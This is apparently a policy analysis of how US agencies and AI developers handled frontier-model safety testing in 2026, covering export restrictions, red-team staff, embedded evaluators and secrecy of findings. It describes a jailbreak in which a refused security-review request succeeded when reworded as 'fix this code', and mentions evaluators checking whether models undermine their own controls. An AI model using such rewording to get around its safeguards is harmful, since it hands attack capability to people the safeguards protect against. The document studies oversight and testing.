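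CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". This verdict is known only through Anthropic, and Infosecurity Magazine also attributes it to the company. Anthropic gave no test results, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISI tried to find new jailbreaks or mainly checked that the reported one no longer worked.

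An unnamed US official gave Axios a less flattering account. Anthropic's engineers had come to Washington hoping to show that they had already solved the problem and were only making final adjustments. CAISI and the NSA told them that the changes were not good enough, and Anthropic had to make more. Agency heads then approved the result one by one.

Both accounts could be accurate, since CAISI may have thought the safeguards very strong overall but objected to one gap. But if CAISI rated the original safeguards that highly, its opinion can't have been a reason for restricting the model. The official's account also implies that the government dropped its reported demand for safeguards nobody could bypass, since it accepted a classifier that occasionally misses even the technique it was trained to stop.

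### How the government handled other releases in 2026

OpenAI went through a milder version of this process with GPT-5.6. At the US government's request, it delayed the full public launch and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". On 3 July the model was still on hold, and OpenAI was holding daily technical discussions with officials, a source told Axios. OpenAI fully launched GPT-5.6 Sol later that month.

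OpenAI was not privy to the talks between Anthropic and the White House, according to the same source. It therefore could not easily learn from Anthropic's experience what would satisfy the government. Sources familiar with the matter told Axios that a process for approving future models, with clear standards and timelines, still needed a lot of work.

| Model | What the US government did | What the developer decided | What remains unknown |
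|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Approved 111 organisations; asked Anthropic to cut off a telecom company | Cut it off; added about 50 organisations to the list | Whether any evidence of misuse lay behind the request |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Required licences, then withdrew the requirement | Shut off both models; added a classifier to Fable 5 | What the government's own tests found |
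| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a delay | Limited the model to vetted partners, then launched it in July | Whether a test result prompted the request; what had to change before launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | According to a US official, wanted American agencies to test every new frontier model before UK AISI | Gave UK AISI access before release | What American agencies tested and found |

The government got what it wanted from OpenAI without an export restriction, and it had also persuaded Anthropic to drop the telecom company with a request. June may have been different because Fable 5 was already on sale. A company has much more reason to resist taking a product away from paying customers than delaying a launch. By the time OpenAI received its request, it had probably also seen what could happen to a developer that argued.

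GPT-6 Astra came out after the administration had finalised its voluntary framework, so it could have gone through the new review. Public information about its testing comes mostly from UK AISI and OpenAI. OpenAI judged that the model had reached the company's own "Critical" level for cyber capability. Astra's release suggests that very high cyber capability does not automatically keep a model off the market. It is less clear whether the model was released because the American review found its safeguards adequate or because the review had no power to stop the launch.

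Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in September. Google DeepMind had an agreement with CAISI, but it is unclear whether the centre tested the model or whether the government asked Google to change anything, so the release adds little to the comparison.

### How findings and decisions were connected

The June case shows that a company's finding can lead to an export restriction in about a day, even when no government test has started the process. It also shows that whether a government acts doesn't depend only on how serious the finding is. UK AISI had already developed a partial jailbreak of Fable 5 that sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a cyber-attack. This appears more serious than Amazon's finding, and Anthropic disclosed it on launch day, but it led to no known restriction. The head of one of the world's largest companies took Amazon's finding directly to the Treasury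 Secretary, which may have mattered more than its technical content.

Government testers seem to have had more influence on when the restriction ended. If the official Axios cited is right, CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes and so prolonged the shutdown. Lutnick, who could withdraw the controls, was waiting for their judgement.

A single case can't show how much the jailbreak contributed to the restriction. Other models could produce the same output and were not restricted, so the output alone was not enough. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request although no jailbreak of it had become public, so officials did not need a public jailbreak to intervene. Both facts fit the explanation that the administration wanted to vet any model at Mythos's level, in which case Amazon's finding may mainly have affected the timing. According to Herrera and Nolan's summary of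 Washington Post reporting, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched, which also fits this explanation.

The most useful missing evidence is the date of the government's own tests. The official who spoke to Axios said that the government ran them "once it became apparent that the issue needed to be addressed", which could mean before or after the letter of 12 June. Officials had about a day to reproduce the jailbreak and judge how dangerous it was if they tested before the letter; otherwise, Commerce restricted two models based on another company's report.

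## Developers' red-team staff in government tests and talks

Government testers rely on a developer's red-team staff to help set up a test, answer questions during it and fix the problems it reveals. In June 2026 Anthropic's technical staff also had to persuade officials that Claude Fable 5 was safe enough to put back on sale.

### What a developer's staff know

When a guarded model refuses to write an exploit, the tester often can't tell which safeguard stopped the request. The developer's staff can find out, because they know what each classifier reads, how suspicious a request must look to be blocked, and which harmless requests the company blocks as a precaution.

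They also know which attacks have failed. Without that knowledge, a tester with five days could spend two of them rediscovering an attack that the company stopped months ago. Testers still have reason to retry some failed attacks, because a new model or classifier may be vulnerable to attacks that its predecessor resisted.

Staff can also search past traffic, which Anthropic keeps for 30 days on its most capable models. After someone reports a jailbreak, staff could check whether other customers had already used it. Government testers normally see only their own sessions.

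To reproduce a jailbreak, staff need the prompt and the same model version, system prompt and safeguard settings. They also need enough attempts, because a model's answers vary. If a jailbreak works 20 per cent of the time, ten attempts will all fail about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). With 30 attempts, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 0.1 per cent. A developer's staff can run hundreds of attempts without risking a ban.

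### The jobs they do

Developers' staff do five different jobs in government testing, and each leaves the testers with something to check for themselves.

| Job | What the developer's staff do | What testers need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the model | Supply the agreed version, switch off the agreed safeguards, explain the design | That the version and settings match the description |
| Working beside evaluators | Answer questions, repair faults in the set-up | That the staff's advice has not narrowed the search |
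| Reproducing a jailbreak | Repeat the attack, measure how often it works, try it on other models | That the staff tried variations as well as the reported prompt |
| Building the fix | Retrain a classifier or change the product | That the fix stops new versions of the attack |
| Explaining the risk | Tell officials what an attacker could gain | That the explanation matches the testers' own results |

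Developers need the same people for some of these jobs. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. Government testers want help from these specialists when the company is busiest preparing a launch.

### Who took part in the June 2026 talks

A Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *Anthropic, Trump Officials Seek Deal on Restoring Powerful Model Access*, named three Anthropic specialists who joined the talks in Washington on 15 June. It gives their positions but not what each did at the meeting. The table adds other participants named in that report and by Axios.

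| Participant | Position | Known part in the talks |
|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Carlini | Anthropic security researcher | Attended on 15 June; went to Washington to explain the safeguards |
| Logan Graham | Head of Anthropic's team that evaluates models for risks | Attended on 15 June |
| Dave Orr | Anthropic's head of safeguards | Attended on 15 June |
| Tom Brown | Anthropic co-founder | Spoke to Lutnick and Cairncross that weekend; later discussed the models' behaviour with government specialists |
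| Sarah Heck | Anthropic's policy chief | Became more involved as the talks grew more technical |
| Sean Cairncross | National Cyber Director | Led the 15 June talks together with the Commerce Department |
| CAISI | Commerce Department's testing centre | Took part on 15 June; later found Anthropic's first changes inadequate |
| NSA | Defense Department | Joined technical discussions; also found the first changes inadequate |
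| Howard Lutnick | Commerce Secretary | Took part in weekend conversations but not the 15 June meeting |
| Matt Garman | Head of Amazon's cloud business | Joined some discussions with officials |

The Journal reports that CAISI had evaluated Fable 5 before release, which partly answers the question of which American agency tested it. The Journal doesn't specify whether CAISI attacked the model's safeguards or only measured its capabilities.

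Carlini was an unusual advocate for the release. In March, according to the Journal's profile of him, *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves* (Hindustan Times), he showed about 700 cybersecurity researchers that he could use Anthropic's AI to find and exploit serious bugs, including one in the Linux operating system. Two days later he wrote to colleagues, "I don't think we should release Mythos yet." In June he was on a team that argued the world was better off with Fable 5 on the market. His earlier warning made it harder to dismiss him as a salesman, but he still worked for a company that was preparing to go public and had just lost its newest products.

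Brown's role grew over the following days. In *White House warms to Anthropic after replacing "weirdo" Dario Amodei in talks*, Thubron cites WIRED's report that negotiations improved once Brown and Heck represented the company in key discussions and Amodei stopped taking part directly. One of Axios' sources disputed that anyone had replaced Amodei, and said Brown was useful because he had the technical knowledge to discuss the models' behaviour in detail with government specialists.

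### What the technical staff could settle

Anthropic's staff could determine what Amazon's technique did. They tried to get the exploit demonstration from eight other models, and all eight produced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small models. Government testers could repeat this comparison without relying on Anthropic's word. Staff could also measure how often the new classifier stopped the technique and how many more harmless requests it blocked.

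None of these measurements could determine how much risk the government should accept. Reuters' *Anthropic and US officials meeting Monday to resolve dispute over export curbs* (2026) reported that Anthropic's technical staff had met officials virtually every day since 12 June. But a person close to the talks told AFP that the two sides were still not discussing an end to the restrictions after the 15 June meeting (*No breakthrough in Anthropic talks with Trump administration*, 2026). Some officials also wanted Anthropic to acknowledge that it could have handled the launch and its communication with the White House better, a demand that no test result could have met.

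On 27 June, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that some agencies had decided Fable 5 could safely return, while the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to approve it. The agencies may have had the same results but been willing to accept different amounts of risk. The NSA may also have had its own results that the other agencies hadn't seen.

In later calls, technical staff discussed what evidence Anthropic would need to provide about jailbreaks, Thubron reports. Staff can work out how many attempts would show that an attack succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, but officials have to decide whether 1 per cent is low enough. Their answer should depend on what the attacker gets and how quickly the developer responds. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* calls this the real question. Until officials choose a threshold, a developer can't know when it has improved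 its classifier enough.

Michael Horowitz, a former Defense Department official, told the Journal that the government and Anthropic clearly could not communicate effectively, and that more technical exchanges should lead to better decisions. More exchanges before the launch would probably have helped officials understand what a narrow jailbreak was before Amazon reported one, but they might have done less to reduce the distrust.

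### Anthropic's commitments of 30 June

When Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic offered to make much of this help permanent. It promised the US government:

- expanded early access to models that "materially advance" capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside the evaluators;
- quick investigation and notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, plus the new safeguards built in response, so that the government can test them;
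- its reports on malicious activity before publication, and participation in the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities set up under Executive Order 14409;
- dedicated teams for joint research, a "significant" allocation of computing power, and help from its red-teaming experts.

Anthropic did not specify how early the access would be, how many staff it would assign or how much computing power it would give. The commitment also leaves some important judgements to the company. For example, Anthropic promised to report "significant" jailbreaks but considered Amazon's finding minor. Under a strict reading, it might not have had to report the jailbreak that led to the restriction.

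Anthropic had already kept part of the second promise when it made it, because CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards. It also announced a public programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 and a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. The clearest later sign that Anthropic kept its word came on 2 September, when Lutnick said, "They've done what we asked," in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). He added that the administration now trusted the company. His opinion matters because he could have restored the controls, but his remark doesn't show which commitments Anthropic had met, or how fully.

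### The September pledges on embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei proposed the idea, and Altman committed OpenAI to it on 12 September. Both companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Embedded evaluators come from private organisations, so they don't replace government testers. They could, however, see much of what a developer's red team sees.

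By late November both companies had begun, on different terms.

| Developer | Evaluator | Task | Published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments | Employee-like access; METR publishes the results |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Examining safety practices | Anthropic pays for the work |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls | Six people for four months |
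| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | METR sets its priorities within agreed access |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, an evaluator of biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm. OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can use some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

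On its published terms, OpenAI's programme is narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Critics interviewed in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

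The limits on conversation matter because staff can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. Employees may also hesitate to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this.

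### Whether the developer's help biases a test

Testers who depend on a developer's staff may start to judge risks the way the developer does, even if the staff are honest. Staff suggest which attacks are worth trying, explain why a strange result is harmless, and supply the categories for the findings. Anthropic called Amazon's jailbreak minor because the output fell within its own safety margin. A tester who used that category would probably have agreed without asking whether the margin was in the right place.

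The usual argument for involving developers' red-team staff is that government testers miss weaknesses without their help. UK AISI's 2025 work supports this, since OpenAI thought an outsider would have struggled to find some of the failures UK AISI found. But the GAO got past the safeguards of four chatbots without help, and Amazon found a gap in Fable 5 that Anthropic's staff and invited red teams had left open. Inside help seems most valuable for finding weaknesses that depend on how a system is built. Unaided tests are better evidence of what an ordinary customer could do.

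In the June talks, CAISI and the NSA reportedly rejected Anthropic's first changes, which is some evidence that testers can work closely with a developer and still disagree with it. However, the US official who described the rejection had reason to present the agencies as rigorous.

Testers can get most of the benefit of inside help and limit the bias by working in two stages. They first attack the model without advice and record their conclusions, then receive the developer's design documents and list of failed attacks and try again. Comparing the two stages shows how much the help contributed. When a developer fixes a jailbreak, testers can keep several variations of it secret until the fix is ready, so that the developer's staff can't train the classifier on them. Both practices take time, and time is short when the government may have a model for 30 days at most.

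Evaluators also need to choose their own methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outside teams early versions of its models and letting them do this. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks for more:

- full editorial control for the evaluator, and no payment that depends on the findings;
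- no other significant business between the evaluator and the developer;
- several evaluators with different expertise, who can publish their disagreements;
- private conversations with relevant staff, and access equal to that of senior employees doing similar work;
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.

Several signatories work for evaluators that would benefit from better access, though the conditions also restrict what evaluators may accept. Accenture appears to fall short of the second condition, since it has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

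Evaluators who can't get full access can still disclose what they were unable to check. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential to its agreement with OpenAI. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

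Government testers could publish similar statements about the help they received. They might also avoid relying on one company for computing power. Computing power from Anthropic could let CAISI run tests that its small budget would not cover, but the centre might then find it harder to publish a result that put the arrangement at risk.

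## Who sees the findings, and how independent the testers are

In early June 2026, three weeks before Anthropic offered CAISI computing power, White House officials told the centre to stop issuing its assessments of AI models. The administration has also kept the NSA's benchmark classified and has not released the testing framework it completed in August.

### The halt in CAISI's reports

In May, about a week after the Commerce Department announced CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, the announcement disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). A Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, attributes the removal to White House officials.

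According to the unnamed people in that report, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Others complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said the entire administration was working closely together.

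The halt was partial. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), and UK AISI and CAISI published one of Kimi K3 six days later. Officials may have made an exception because both models are Chinese and Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish assessments of Chinese models. The Kimi K3 report does not name the American models used for comparison, though CAISI named its comparison models in earlier reports.

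The stated reason doesn't fit the timing well. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the framework required by the order was ready by its deadline at the start of August. If CAISI was waiting only for the framework, it could have resumed publishing then. But in late November, the centre's NIST page still featured the July assessment of GLM-5.2 as its news. Officials could reply that they were still carrying out the order, since talks on next steps continued after the deadline.

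Members of both parties objected. In a letter of 26 June 2026, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its findings "to the extent possible", arguing that this helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models. On 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick why officials had blocked the reports and requested an answer by 1 September. He also complained that CAISI no longer published results on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship, topics the Action Plan specifically mentions. CAISI's summaries for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such results.

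| Material | Who can see it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's tests of Chinese models | CAISI and other agencies | Reports up to July 2026 |
| CAISI's tests of unreleased American models | CAISI, other agencies and, at least in part, the developer | Mostly what the developer chooses to report |
| The NSA's benchmark and threshold | Officials with clearance | Nothing |
| The NSA's assessment of a model | The NSA, and the developer if the NSA's director agrees | Nothing |
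| The August framework | The administration and, presumably, companies taking part | A general description |
| UK AISI's tests | The British government, allies and developers | Selected results, with methods |

UK AISI also withholds some results, but it has continued to publish detailed ones. In July, while CAISI was under the halt, UK AISI released its own cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

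### The unpublished August framework

CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. By then, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, the group wants the terms of participation, the names of participating companies, the rules on access to models and the contracts. It asked the court for an injunction covering only unclassified records.

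The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to produce key documents. The framework was therefore still secret in early November. The public summary of the refusal does not give its legal basis. Classification could justify withholding the benchmark, but is a less obvious reason to withhold a list of participating companies. The Act also exempts other material, such as trade secrets.

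Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) names BIS, the export-control bureau, as a defendant. The group evidently thinks BIS may have relevant records, but this doesn't show that the framework gives BIS a role. The documents could show whether officials planned to use voluntary test results in export decisions.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products. The order itself gives officials no such power, but the claim has some support because OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 when the government asked.

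### CAISI's money, leadership and reporting line

CAISI's annual budget of $10 million is about one-eighth of UK AISI's, according to the Associated Press. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The funding ratios differ because Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI in 2026, including half of a two-year, $10 million federal loan. By either ratio, UK AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million. In April, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked for more money for both NIST and CAISI.

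CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job in April after four days. Tom's Hardware reports that he had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take it, but White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

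Burns had a possible conflict of interest in testing Anthropic's models because he used to work there, but he had already given up his shares. The usual remedy for any remaining conflict would be to keep him out of decisions about the company. His removal showed that the White House could replace the head of the testing centre at will, so any later director would have reason to worry about being removed over an unwelcome finding.

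On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the account. Reuters had reported in October that CAISI officials were to move to the White House, which makes the account more plausible.

CAISI already had little formal independence, although the Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. No statute establishes the centre, and its acting head works for Lutnick. An informal reporting line mainly makes responsibility harder to trace, because if someone at the White House asked for changes to a finding, there might be no written instruction for Congress or a court to obtain.

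The Commerce Department also weakened a more general protection that summer. Its new scientific integrity policy, issued on 19 August, no longer promises to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). A U.S. Senate letter of 14 October 2026 lists NIST among the department's agencies whose data the public relies on. Both letters are mainly about census and economic statistics, and neither accuses anyone of altering an AI test. But the policy applies across the department, so a CAISI scientist who came under pressure would now have weaker grounds for objecting.

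### The case for secrecy and central direction

Some test material is plainly dangerous to publish. A working jailbreak or an unpatched flaw would help attackers immediately. Publishing a benchmark's tasks would also make the benchmark less useful, because developers could train models on those tasks, deliberately or by accident.

The argument for hiding the threshold is that developers and hostile intelligence services could exploit it. If the NSA announced that a model becomes "covered" when it solves 70 per cent of a certain set of tasks, a developer could aim for 69 per cent to avoid review, and a hostile intelligence service would know which unreviewed models were worth trying first.

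When the Pentagon's weapons-testing office removed its public reports in 2026, a Defense Department official similarly argued that adversaries could use AI to combine them into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Reports on AI tests could pose the same risk, since several that look harmless might together reveal which attacks a company's safeguards handle badly.

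Developers may also share more if testers keep it confidential. In 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI its unreleased safeguards and its monitors' written reasoning, which it is unlikely to have shared for immediate publication. Both published accounts once the work was done. Testers can therefore keep material confidential during a test and still report publicly afterwards, at least if the report leaves out the attack methods.

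Supporters of closer White House control argue that it could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press reports. The June case gives them a reason to want this, because Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in the decisions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, even though it seems to have tested Fable 5 in the days before the shutdown. Decisions might also be quicker if testers reported directly to the people making them. In June, several agency heads had to approve Anthropic's changes one by one.

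The British institute is also close to the centre of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the Prime Minister on AI. According to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than CAISI. So closeness to political leaders can help a tester without stopping it from publishing. Washington's closer reporting line is more worrying because it comes with fewer public reports, less job security and no legal protection.

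### What outsiders can't check

A secret test can be wrong without anybody outside noticing. Suppose a benchmark has 40 equally hard tasks, and a model counts as covered if it solves at least 20. A model that solves 45 per cent of such tasks on average would reach 20 by luck about 32 per cent of the time. An outside statistician who saw the design would ask for more tasks or repeated runs. The NSA's staff may well have thought of this, but nobody without clearance can find out.

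Publication also lets readers see when a result deserves less weight. For example, UK AISI disclosed that a router in its Zero Energy range was misconfigured. Without that disclosure, readers would probably have drawn a stronger conclusion from the success rate than the evidence supported.

Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened to a CAISI test, but Anthropic and an unnamed official each released the findings that suited them. Anthropic reported CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards, and the official reported that CAISI had rejected the company's first fix. CAISI published nothing that would let readers compare the two accounts.

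Secrecy also has a commercial cost. Five Democratic senators argued in a letter of 3 August 2026 that customers who can't predict when the U.S. government will restrict an American model may choose a Chinese one. They noted that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June restriction. That is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons, but their general point about customers' need to plan is sound. The senators asked for the public standards officials use and were willing to receive sensitive details in a classified annex.

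Based on their request, officials could reasonably keep the tasks, prompts and unfixed weaknesses secret but publish what kind of result triggers a review, how many runs the testers made and how uncertain the result is. The exact threshold is the hardest item to decide on, because publishing it would help both critics checking for fairness and developers trying to stay under it.

### The NSA's double role and the proposal for outside assessors

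The NSA both sets the threshold for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that this concentrates authority without outside validation. If the benchmark measured the wrong skills, the NSA would still find that its designations matched its standard. The mistake would be discovered only if someone compared the standard with evidence from elsewhere.

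The NSA has good reasons to be involved, since it knows how real attackers work and much of that knowledge is classified. It must also consult other officials, but they help write the standard, so they are poorly placed to audit it. The NSA also collects foreign intelligence, which gives it an interest in powerful hacking tools. That interest is another reason to have someone else check its assessments, though it doesn't mean the NSA would misjudge a model.

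The Federation's proposal, written by Mingyan Liu, would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. They have secure buildings and experience with classified cyber work. Their contracts limit outside business, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services under the FedRAMP security programme.

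An extra assessor would add delay and expense. The Federation considers this manageable because the contracts, staff and facilities already exist. It is probably right about the facilities, but less certainly right about the staff, because people who can test frontier models are scarce. The delay would presumably come before the government's 30-day access window, while a developer waited to learn whether its model was covered.

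These centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. The Federation counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, but a centre that relies on an agency for future work may hesitate to call that agency's benchmark flawed. The centres could catch technical errors, but they would be a weaker check on political pressure, especially if their reports also stayed classified.

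The Federation also wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for "trusted partners" based on what an organisation does. A rural power company, for example, could check whether it qualified for early access to a model and complain if a similar company got access first. NIST would need staff to write and update the criteria. Attackers might also learn from the criteria what kinds of organisation hold unreleased models, though they could already guess most of that.

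### Bills in Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing role into law. According to Transformer, the House science committee worked on the bill in the last week of June. The bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that a House procedural rule then allowed, and order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth may conflict with safety. A legal basis would make CAISI harder to abolish, but the bill as described would not require developers to submit models.

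The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, comes closest of the proposals to mandatory testing. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI and make it a separate office within the Commerce Department. CAISI would license private auditors, and frontier developers would have to hire one, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. As of July, the bill's sponsors had not introduced it and were trying to pass parts of it separately. It had lost most Democratic support because of a provision overriding state AI laws.

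Neither proposal was law when Transformer described them, and any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. OpenAI has also called for a stronger CAISI. Its support helps the bills' chances but is politically awkward for the centre, which tests OpenAI's models.

A statute would not guarantee public reports either. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office is legally required to publish its annual reports online, but it now restricts them to people with a Defense Department access card, according to Military Times. The office had already lost about 74 per cent of its staff and nearly 80 per cent of its budget. A law meant to keep CAISI's findings public would therefore need to protect CAISI's funding and let someone outside the Commerce Department enforce publication.

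## How disagreements over findings are handled without an agreed standard

Even if CAISI published every finding, a developer and a government could still disagree about how dangerous a finding was. In June 2026, Anthropic and US officials studied Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic concluded the jailbreak it described was minor, while the Commerce Department treated it as serious enough to take the model off the market. The two had no agreed scale for rating jailbreaks, and Anthropic proposed one only after the dispute was over.

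### What the two sides could disagree about

Katie Moussouris, who read the paper, gives the most detailed public account of Amazon's technique in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers collected open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and added new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches.

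A script that tests a patch usually has to try to trigger the flaw to show that it is gone, so the same script can work as a simple exploit against an unpatched system. Such a script may be the exploit code that Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June. That would explain why Moussouris saw ordinary defensive work and officials saw a way to attack. Kahn (2026) makes a similar point about the patches in *‘Fix this code’*, since the model had to find the vulnerabilities before it could fix them.

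Two people could accept all of this and still disagree about the risk, because their judgment depends on what they compare Fable 5 with. It clearly helped more than a text editor would have, but it may have added nothing for an attacker who already had a GPT-5.5 subscription.

They could also disagree about whether a narrow jailbreak matters. Anthropic rates narrow jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity, even when they unblock something harmful, because they limit what an attacker can do. But one new flaw in software that every hospital runs could do more damage than a hundred flaws in obscure programs.

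A narrow jailbreak may also be the first step towards a wider one. UK AISI needed only about two more days to extend its own Fable 5 jailbreak from single questions to some multi-step attacks. Amazon's technique might not have developed the same way, and testers would have to try variations of it on harder tasks to find out.

How much remaining risk to accept is a separate question, and the answer can't be zero. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. That same month, other officials were reportedly demanding safeguards nobody could bypass. The proof doesn't establish how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find, which officials would need to know to set a realistic limit.

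When the evidence is thin, the outcome depends largely on which side has the burden of proof. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the government had only "verbal evidence", and the administration's reply that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic had to show that Fable 5 was safe. If officials had needed to prove that it was dangerous, it would probably have stayed on sale that weekend.

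Officials could defend that choice by pointing out that a company can resume selling a product, but nobody can take back an attack method once criminals have it. But any competitor's unverified claim could then be enough to shut down a model.

Without agreed answers to these questions, similar findings can lead to very different results. CNAS reports that in April 2026 UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. It was much broader than Amazon's jailbreak, and in UK AISI's own tests GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos Preview on expert-level cyber tasks. The finding led to no known export restriction. OpenAI may have had time to fix the problem quietly, so the cases are not identical, but the jailbreak's breadth alone did not determine how the US government responded.

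### Anthropic's tests of weaker models

Anthropic's main evidence, published on 30 June, was a comparison with other models. In its tests, weaker models such as Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8 also found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested, five of them its own, reproduced the one exploit.

If Anthropic's tests were fair, they are strong evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't have got elsewhere. Anthropic did not publish its prompts, the number of attempts, or how much help each model was given. Finding a flaw is much easier when a model is told which function contains it than when it has to search a whole program. Some of the vulnerabilities were also already public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them.

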